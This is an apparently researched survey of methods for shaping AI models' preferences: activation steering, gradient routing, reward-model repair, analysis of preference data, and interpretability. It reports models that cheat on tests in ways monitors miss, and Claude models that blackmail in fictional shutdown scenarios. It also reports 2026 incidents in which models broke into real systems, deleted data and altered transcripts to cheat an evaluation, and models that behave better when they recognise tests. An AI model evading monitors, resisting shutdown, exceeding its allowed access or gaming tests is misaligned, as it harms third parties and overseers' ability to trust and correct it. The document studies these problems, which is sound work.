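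The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features that had become most active and steered the original model with each one. Ten stood out for producing misaligned answers without making the model incoherent. The strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

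Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to write as malicious or sarcastic characters during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice then makes these characters more active, because they are more likely to give bad advice, and the model takes on their other traits too. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects among personas.

The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. The researchers trained models on datasets of 6,000 examples, varying the proportion that were bad. Misalignment appeared in their behavioural tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was clearly more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

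This supports the evidence claim well, but the researchers already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. They also compared models before and after a short round of fine-tuning on narrow data. Commercial post-training is much longer and more varied, so a bad lesson would be harder to pick out from everything else that changed.

The repair used ordinary training. After 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code, the misaligned model gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Fine-tuning on correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%, even though the original problem came from training on code. On a broader set of tests, some misbehaviour did not return fully to normal levels.

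Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to stop the model from learning such a lesson. Developers find a direction for the unwanted concept and subtract it from the activations throughout fine-tuning, much as Gilg and colleagues did with Gemma's preference vector in a finished model. The model then has to fit the training data without using that direction. For example, it might learn to write insecure code without drawing on a malicious character. Preventative steering instead supplies the unwanted concept during training so that the weights need not learn it.

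Ablating a concept should work best when the network can explain the data without it. If the concept is the only good explanation, training strongly favors rebuilding it elsewhere in the network. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a proposal from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives this warning about a related method that removes a concept's direction from the training updates. Gemma could still choose normally without its preference vector, which also suggests that a network may have other directions it can use instead.

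### Giving unwanted behaviour its own part of the network

Developers can also decide in advance where a network will store something, so that they can remove it later. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which shows how the error on an example would change if the weight did. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form,

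change in weight = − step size × mask × gradient

The weight can learn from the example if the mask is 1, but not if it is 0. If unwanted examples can change only a reserved set of weights, developers can delete those weights after training.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method and tried it on an agent that moved around a grid of 25 squares. The researchers wanted the agent to end up at a diamond and not at a ghost. They could see which it had reached only some of the time, and the agent could tell in advance when they would. When they trained it the ordinary way, penalizing every ghost they saw, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when observed and to seek out nearby ghosts when not.

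To test gradient routing, the researchers gave the agent one module for each destination. When they could see which destination the agent reached, they trained only the matching module, and after training they used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares under observation, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation. The experiment is tiny, but it is a rare case of engineers building separate parts for two competing goals and then choosing between them.

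The labels do not have to cover every relevant example. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the activations. That number also came to represent related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", and increasing it made the model write about California. The researchers call this effect absorption. Once the reserved part of the network has useful features for a topic, the model uses them on unlabelled examples too, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn them.

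Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used an improved version of gradient routing to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The removed knowledge was hard to recover, whereas many of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested only hid knowledge. The model needed 92 million tokens of further training to relearn the biology, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. Leaving biology articles out of the training data was about as hard to reverse (85 to 92 million tokens), but gradient routing did less harm to other knowledge for the same loss of biology. Gradient routing needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge.

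Knowledge of biology is easier to label than a preference. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, came closer to preferences by routing a tendency to cheat. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to return a solution and code to test that solution. The model could cheat by writing a test that always passed, dropping a rule from the test or swapping in an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor could detect only the first of these methods.

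When the researchers penalised the answers the monitor flagged, the model stopped writing such tests but dropped a rule in about 26% of its answers. A developer who trusted the monitor would have thought the cheating was over. With gradient routing, flagged answers kept their full reward but could change only a removable set of added neurons. By the end of training, the full model often cheated, but it almost never cheated in any way once the researchers removed the added neurons. Without them, it also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model on a version where cheating was impossible.

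The hidden forms of cheating probably never took hold because the visible form kept earning full reward, so training did not push the model toward them. Preventative steering reduced cheating in the same test but did not eliminate it, and it left the model worse at the puzzles. The main gradient routing experiment needed a second, similar set of tasks that left no room for cheating. Gradient routing also needs a monitor that catches at least one common form of cheating, because otherwise there is nothing to route.

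### Labels as a switch

Tagging pretraining data can let operators control a model's behavior after training. The forum post *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* describes experiments from the paper *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Classifiers tagged each sentence or line of code in the training data as good or bad, and the model learned to predict these tags along with the text. When running the model, the operator started its reply with the good tag and set the probability of the bad tag to zero.

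According to the post, the paper estimated that teaching the distinction throughout pretraining was about ten times as effective as adding it afterwards. Tagging also worked better than removing the bad text. Removal tended to make the model less capable. Labelled examples of bad behaviour can also teach a model what to avoid. The experiments covered three simple behaviours in fairly small models.

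The post proposes similar tags for deceit, power-seeking and other dangerous behaviour. Before setting the deceit tag's probability to zero, operators could also monitor it for signs that the model was about to deceive. This would work only for the kinds of deceit that the classifiers had recognised and the model had learned to label. The post acknowledges that a skilled attacker could probably bypass the tags, that a superintelligent system might invent new kinds of bad behaviour, and that changing the categories would mean repeating expensive pretraining. A tag, like a prompt, affects the model only because training taught the model to respond to it.

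### Repairing the reward model

In much of post-training, the signal comes from a reward model, a separate network that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. It learns from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. If R is the score, the reward model's probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

A lead of 1 point gives a probability of about 73%. Any flaw in the scores can become a flaw in the preferences of the model trained on them.

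*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looked for changes that reverse these scores without changing what an answer says. In one example, the reward model correctly preferred the statement that the Declaration of Independence was signed on August 2, 1776. After the researchers added a warning that this answer might be misleading and a note that the wrong answer was "helpful and safe", the reward model preferred the wrong answer. Paraphrasing could have the same effect, as could a single trigger word in a reward model trained on poisoned data.

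The study attributes these reversals to unstable features, which help predict human preferences in the training data but shift when the wording changes. Sparse autoencoders made the reversals much easier to detect. On safety-related answers, a classifier that read the raw activations of an 8-billion-parameter reward model spotted reversals due to paraphrasing 50.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. A classifier that read the autoencoder's features was right 94.6% of the time.

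The researchers tried two repairs without changing the reward model's weights. One suppressed the features that the changes had made too active. The other used all the features to learn a small correction to the final score. The table shows, for the same reward model, the share of reversed preferences each repair corrected and the share of unaltered pairs the model still ranked correctly.

| Change to the answers | Suppression: reversals fixed | Suppression: unaltered pairs | Correction: reversals fixed | Correction: unaltered pairs |
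|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 29.5 | 85.8 | 20.5 | 93.8 |
| Added phrases | 25.2 | 83.9 | 81.3 | 96.1 |

The learned correction handled added phrases well, but both methods fixed less than a third of the reversals caused by paraphrasing, the most ordinary of the changes. Suppression was better against the trigger word, fixing 95.1% of reversals in the poisoned model, compared with 21.3% for the correction. But in a smaller reward model, suppressing features to deal with paraphrases lowered accuracy on a general benchmark from 83.0% to 59.6%, while the correction left it unchanged. The study did not train a language model with a repaired reward model, so the effect on a model's own preferences is unknown.

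People can sometimes correct the signal themselves. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) built a system that identifies the considerations behind a person's choices, such as privacy or emotional depth, and lets the person edit its inferences. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, each with about 450 people, these edits could improve the system's predictions of people's other choices. These are small models of individual people's tastes, but a developer could use the same idea to check what a reward model has learned.

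### Reading preference data before training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) start with the preference data instead. Their pipeline runs a sparse autoencoder over every pair of answers in the dataset, groups features that tend to occur together, and looks for groups that are more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Each such group suggests something the model might learn from the data.

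The researchers tested the pipeline on Dolci, an open dataset, by training Llama-3.1-8B on it with DPO. The predicted changes in broad features of the answers closely matched the actual changes (R² = 0.9). The match was weaker for changes that depended on the type of request (R² = 0.58). They measured the changes on requests from Dolci itself, so predictions for very different requests might be less accurate.

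The pipeline found lessons that nobody would have intended to teach. Some preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and the trained models became less likely to refuse harmful ones. This may explain why Olmo-3-7B's preference for safety fell during DPO, since Dolci is part of the Olmo 3 training recipe. Other examples taught the model to flatter people about their physics theories, or to add links, almost always invented, to answers on sensitive topics.

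Once developers have found an unwanted lesson, they can filter out the examples that teach it, steer during training, or use an inoculation prompt, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model attributes it to the prompt. They can also change the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × concept score

The concept score measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose two answers have rewards of 2.0 and 1.5, and flattery scores of 0.8 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the rewards become 1.2 and 1.4, so the less flattering answer now has the higher reward.

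Bhalla and colleagues found that spotting a lesson was easier than removing it cleanly. When they tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds, such as tables and emojis, usually became rarer too. Using scores from sparse autoencoders caused less spillover but also had a weaker effect on the target. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without raising refusals of harmless ones. On four narrower behaviours, including flattery about physics and inventing links, even the best method gave a statistically reliable improvement only for invented links.

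The proposed explanation is that concepts are correlated. A model that flatters people about physics probably flatters them about other things, and the dataset contained too few examples of general flattery to act on. Developers who want to change one preference without changing related ones therefore face much the same problem in training as in steering.

### Intentional design and the risk of spoiling the measure

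Goodfire wants to take this further with a programme it calls intentional design. Interpretability tools would show what a model is about to learn from each example, and developers would choose which parts to keep. In the company's illustration, a model trains on mathematics problems answered in the voice of a pirate, and ordinary training teaches it both mathematics and pirate talk. Under intentional design, a developer could say "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", and the system would block that part of the update. A language model given written principles might eventually make these choices for every example.

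These are still aims. Goodfire says its present techniques can shape fairly simple behaviours and small circuits, but that tools for interpreting training updates need to get much better. Its main early result is a reduction in hallucinations. The Dolci study, whose researchers thank the wider Goodfire team for the ideas behind it, shows in more detail how well such methods work on realistic data.

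The main objection is that training against an internal measure may make that measure unreliable. Suppose developers fit a probe for deception and reward the model whenever the probe reads low. The model could learn to be honest, or it could learn to represent deception in a way the probe misses. The second outcome is worse than having no probe, since the deception would continue and the developers would have lost a means of detecting it. Ward and colleagues' penalty shows how this can happen. Their monitor did not read activations, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed. By the same reasoning, the toxic persona feature might stop working as an early warning if developers trained models to suppress it.

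Goodfire accepts that simple versions of probe training fail in this way. In its hallucination work, the probe provides the reward but reads the text through a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training can therefore change the probe's reading only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own internals. The company reports that this method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. However, a model could still learn to write false statements that the probe does not detect through the frozen copy.

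Other methods avoid rewarding a clean reading. Data screening changes only the examples the model sees. In gradient routing, the monitor determines which weights an answer can change. In the puzzle experiment, the monitor had no effect on the reward, so the model gained nothing by evading it.

Even so, a method can weaken an internal direction without rewarding the model for doing so. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals by steering activations during training, the refusal vector had less effect on the finished model. A newly computed vector was also weaker than before, but the drop was smaller. They think the model learned to work around the intervention. Steering on the rejected answers instead of the preferred ones worked better and preserved more of the vector's effect.

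Goodfire also suggests guiding training with interpretability tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and testing the finished model with different tools that are slower and more thorough. Nobody has shown that this would keep the tests independent of the training. The company notes that its most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts. If training pushed a model to break that assumption, every tool that relied on it could fail at once.

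## Why developers still rely on training, and what they use interpretability for

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to guide training, not replace it. Leading developers also still rely on training to shape a model's preferences, and use interpretability mostly to check the results and find out what went wrong. Training has recently fixed some serious faults, but in 2026 it also failed in ways that developers' tests had not predicted.

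### Why not train for the behaviour directly?

Sceptics of steering see little sense in training a model at great expense and then adjusting its activations by hand. If the model flatters its users, they argue, its developers could collect better examples or change the reward. This objection draws on the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat hand-crafted ones.

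One researcher who raised this question suggested that a developer may want to describe a change in terms of the many concepts a model learns during training, without knowing how to put it into a prompt or a set of examples. A steering vector can point to the concept itself. It also has far fewer adjustable numbers than fine-tuning does, so it may pick up fewer accidental features of the examples used to make it. Someone else in the discussion answered instead that developers don't always get the goal they trained for.

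A developer could accept the first answer without doubting training, since it means only that steering is a convenient way to express some changes. The case for direct control depends on the second answer, which is the inner alignment problem.

Supporters of training reply that the problem looks easier than it did. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that programmers had no way to write a goal such as human happiness into a computer, because they would have to define it in mathematical operations. Language models learn how people use the word "happiness" from vast amounts of text, so programmers don't have to define it. Training can also get models to act on what people mean. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such training. On this view, training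 only has to point to concepts the model already has, rather than build human values from nothing.

Wentworth's plan also assumes that an AI will have a concept of what the user wants. The two sides disagree about whether training can connect that concept to the model's choices reliably enough. A model can understand an instruction and still not follow it, and supporters of training accept that jailbreaks regularly defeat trained values. They also concede that today's models are an easy case, because most forget everything at the end of a conversation and so their values only have to hold for a short time.

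### What better training has achieved

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. According to Anthropic's summary of its later work, *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test.

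*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the blackmail to a gap in training. Most of the safety examples for Claude 4 were ordinary chats without tool use, so they taught the model little about how to behave as an agent. The researchers think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of which behave badly in science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

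They then trained Sonnet 4 on several kinds of example. The table shows how often it misbehaved, on average, in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
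| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour did little until the examples also included good reasons for it. In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model had no action to take, yet they worked as well as a set 28 times larger and improved behaviour more in a broader automated assessment. Carlsmith's plan depends on this kind of generalisation.

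Training a model on scenarios like those in a test can make the test misleading. Anthropic did this with only two released models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, so these two models' good results on blackmail are weaker evidence than those of later models. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5.

Another method targeted the model's general expectations about AI characters. The researchers trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, the written principles Anthropic wants it to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

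The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. This gives some reassurance about preferences changing under further training, but the test was easy because the reinforcement learning used tasks meant to make the model less harmful. Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. They also found that even Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, a sign that the training had not fully settled which persona the model plays.

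AI agents can now do some of this work themselves. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on an experiment in which Claude agents tackled ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and data, trained a model and tested it, then tried again. Their score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that they closed:

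gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

For example, if a model's score on a test rises from 60 to 90 out of 100, the agents have closed 75% of the gap.

The agents improved all ten, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception in Gemma-2-2B, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. Anthropic cautions that this is not a direct comparison, since the researchers could not test and revise their ideas.

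In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it found a method that used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. These results cover failures that public benchmarks can measure, and the researchers did not test whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

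Steering had a small part in this success. To reduce sycophancy, the agents mostly trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and they steered its activations to get cleaner examples of those answers. Ordinary training on these examples then changed the model's preference. This gives developers a practical reason to steer a model even when they can train it.

### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during safety tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, where a model tries to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The models were also running without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models.

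Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth. Its researchers reran each model from chosen points in the transcript, sometimes after editing the evidence it saw, to see what would change its behaviour.

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the situation | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation | It stopped only when the evidence of a real target was unambiguous |
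| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Decided that the internet was a replica, then realised its mistake and stopped | It usually continued the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target | It attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised this |

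Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think they were attacking simulated targets. It later judged that the models were misaligned in two ways: they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue (biased reasoning), and they were willing to cause harm to complete a task (recklessness). As an example of the biased reasoning, fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

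The models never pursued aims beyond the exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. Their preferences put too much weight on finishing the task and too little on possible harm, which is different from the secret long-term goal described in many arguments for direct control.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, so the tasks probably did not reward it directly. Adding more alignment tasks to the training reduced it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, so better training seems to help, but the rate is still very high.

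The incidents also weaken the evidence from tests. Anthropic says it has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.7 presumably received this training. A model that never blackmails anyone in a test can still attack a company it recognises as real. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, partly because none included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

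Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

### Would direct control have prevented them?

There is little evidence on whether a steering vector that makes a model more honest in conversation would also restrain an agent in the middle of a long cyberattack. The experiments with preference vectors, honesty steering and the Assistant axis used open-weight models on tasks such as conversations, games and choices between two options, which are much shorter than the runs of about 10 to 34 hours in these incidents.

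Anthropic's reruns give some reason to doubt that it would have helped to subtract a vector for the belief that the situation is a test. Doing so might have made Mythos 5 give more weight to signs that the target was real. But when researchers edited the transcript to make those signs clearer, the model acknowledged more risk of harm and mostly carried on. With Opus 4.7, subtracting the vector would not have addressed the problem, because that model had already identified the company as real.

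An honesty vector might have made Mythos 5's reasoning more candid. Anthropic's readings of its activations weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure of the simulation than it claimed. But its behaviour might have stayed the same. The risk-taking vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues studied could change what a model said without changing what it did. Capping activations along the Assistant axis may not have helped either, since the models seem to have been doing their assigned task as the ordinary Assistant.

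The most promising target would be recklessness itself. Engineers would need a direction for how heavily harm counts in a model's decisions, and it would have to work in situations unlike the ones they used to find it. But the risk vectors hardly carried over from one game to the other.

The evidence for conventional safeguards is better. Anthropic believes that cutting the test machines off from the internet, as it had intended, would have prevented all four incidents. When it ran its newer safeguards on the transcripts, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Classifiers made for Claude Fable 5, separate models that block dangerous requests and actions, would have stopped the three main incidents. These measures would have prevented the damage without changing the models' preferences.

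A new monitor that reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts) would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's claims about a simulation led the monitor, too, to classify the attack as harmless.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability began with the larger aim of reverse-engineering the computations inside a network. If researchers could do this completely, they would have a good chance of finding and changing a model's goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up this aim in favour of solving specific safety problems with whatever method works best.

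The team now tries to measure its progress with proxy tasks, tests with a clear result that should improve if the research is working. It regrets not doing this in 2024, when it spent much of the year on sparse autoencoders. Researchers kept improving how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, but this accuracy did not show whether the tools were useful. When the team tried them on practical problems, the results were often disappointing. For example, the team had expected probes built on autoencoder features to generalise better to new kinds of data, but they mostly did not.

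A favourite example of the new approach comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a simple steering vector exposed a problem with the tests themselves. Neel Nanda, who leads the team that adopted this approach, says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that the vector worked better than more complex methods.

Some researchers think this approach gives up too much. In the comments on the announcement, one argued that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have given one. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps, which can greatly reduce risk even if they never solve alignment.

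Another critic argues that pragmatic interpretability risks doing badly both as a practical tool and as a way to understand models. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, yet the results have to compete with those of simpler methods. If only the score on a safety task counts, researchers may stop asking whether they have understood anything. This is a fair warning, but the team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows that researchers who aim at understanding can spend a long time on measures from which they learn little.

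Wentworth's plan for direct control requires knowing where a model keeps its goal and how the rest of the network uses it. A method that improves a safety score may reveal neither, so the case for direct control depends on a kind of research that one of the leading teams has moved away from.

Anthropic has made a similar change. Its interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two main practical aims are to detect misaligned behaviour that does not appear in a model's written reasoning, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

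The first aim is pressing because, according to Lindsey, written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The second aim reflects the incidents of 2026, since investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Both aims support the evidence claim. A developer who uses interpretability to find the cause of a bad preference will usually still correct the preference by training.

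### Turning activations into text

One of Anthropic's newer tools for this work is the natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when this estimate is close to the original activation.

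They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation / average squared distance of activations from their mean)

For example, if the error were 3 and the distance were 10, the FVE would be 0.7. Describing every activation as average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

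This score doesn't depend on whether people can understand the descriptions, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of text, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. They found little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

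Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker before the user mentioned vodka, and long before the model switched to Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

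In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method for tracing a model's computations supported this account.

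The tool also showed that a model can recognise a test without saying so. In one blackmail test, Opus 4.6 behaved well and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers looked for such signs in 16 evaluations. In 10 of them, more than 5% of transcripts contained at least one, compared with 4% in a sample of Anthropic's own coding sessions. In 7 of those 10 evaluations, the model never voiced a suspicion. A perfect score on blackmail is therefore less reassuring, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

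The descriptions are often wrong about details. For instance, one description of a text about Korean history included a source that the text did not mention. Broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur over several neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise checking important findings by other means. They also acknowledge a deeper problem, which is that the verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could infer things that the activation does not contain and might report a thought that the model never had.

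Researchers can make a steering vector by editing a description of an activation. In one experiment, a system prompt told Opus 4.6 that it would earn a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers took descriptions of an activation in the prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

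An engineer can therefore write an intervention in plain English, which partly achieves Wentworth's idea of composing a goal in the AI's internal language. But the edit changed the model's beliefs about its reward, not the strength of its preference for rewards. The method was also unreliable in a poetry test, where changing "rabbit" to "mouse" produced the intended rhyme only about half the time.

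### Steering in safety tests

Anthropic has used steering in its audits of new models, mainly to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but it was much better than earlier models at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for this recognition, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

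The result suggests that the model behaved well partly because it knew it was being tested. But steering has side effects, and a vector that weakens test awareness might also weaken the model's restraint. The 8% figure therefore justifies further investigation, but it isn't a precise estimate of how Sonnet 4.5 behaves in normal use.

The audit of Opus 4.6 used vectors of the same kind. Researchers calculated them by comparing the model's activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested with those on a matched prompt that did not. They kept the steering strength at or below a tenth of the typical size of an activation, which generally left the model's answers coherent. In three of nine alignment tests, the model showed noticeable awareness of being tested without steering. In those three, stronger steering steadily reduced both what the model said about being tested and the signs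 of awareness in its activations.

This steering controls a model's internals directly, but researchers use it to get better evidence about what training has produced. They switch the vector off afterwards, and customers get the unsteered model. Anthropic names classifiers as an example of the safeguards that come with its released models. There seems to be no public case of a leading developer steering a released model to keep it safe.

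### One layer of defence

Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as saying that it can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". A probe that detects no deception may have missed a direction that the model uses. Nanda doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against a superintelligence, but he still thinks the work is worth doing for the systems that precede it.

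He suggested in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful if other techniques filled in the gaps. How much an imperfect technique adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. For example, two monitors that miss 10% and 20% of dangerous actions would together miss only 2% if their failures were independent, but up to 10% if they missed the same actions.

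Monitors that read a model's outputs and reasoning are likely to fail in the same cases, because a model with a convincing but mistaken account of its situation can mislead them all. Reading the model's activations might catch what these monitors miss. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* reported that a clear internal signal accompanies cheating for reward, and that probes can detect it while a model is running. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests of the probes would be valuable.

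This kind of monitoring played no reported part in one of the year's worst incidents. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had studied how to alter these transcripts, and had slightly altered roughly 7% of those that METR evaluated. The investigators could not run the main model again, and neither their report nor OpenAI's mentions reading its activations.

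OpenAI says its existing monitor of written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor was not running. Reading the activations might have helped investigators check the agents' own account. But most interpretability techniques still don't work well on large models that act as agents over long stretches of reasoning, as Google DeepMind's team had warned in its announcement.
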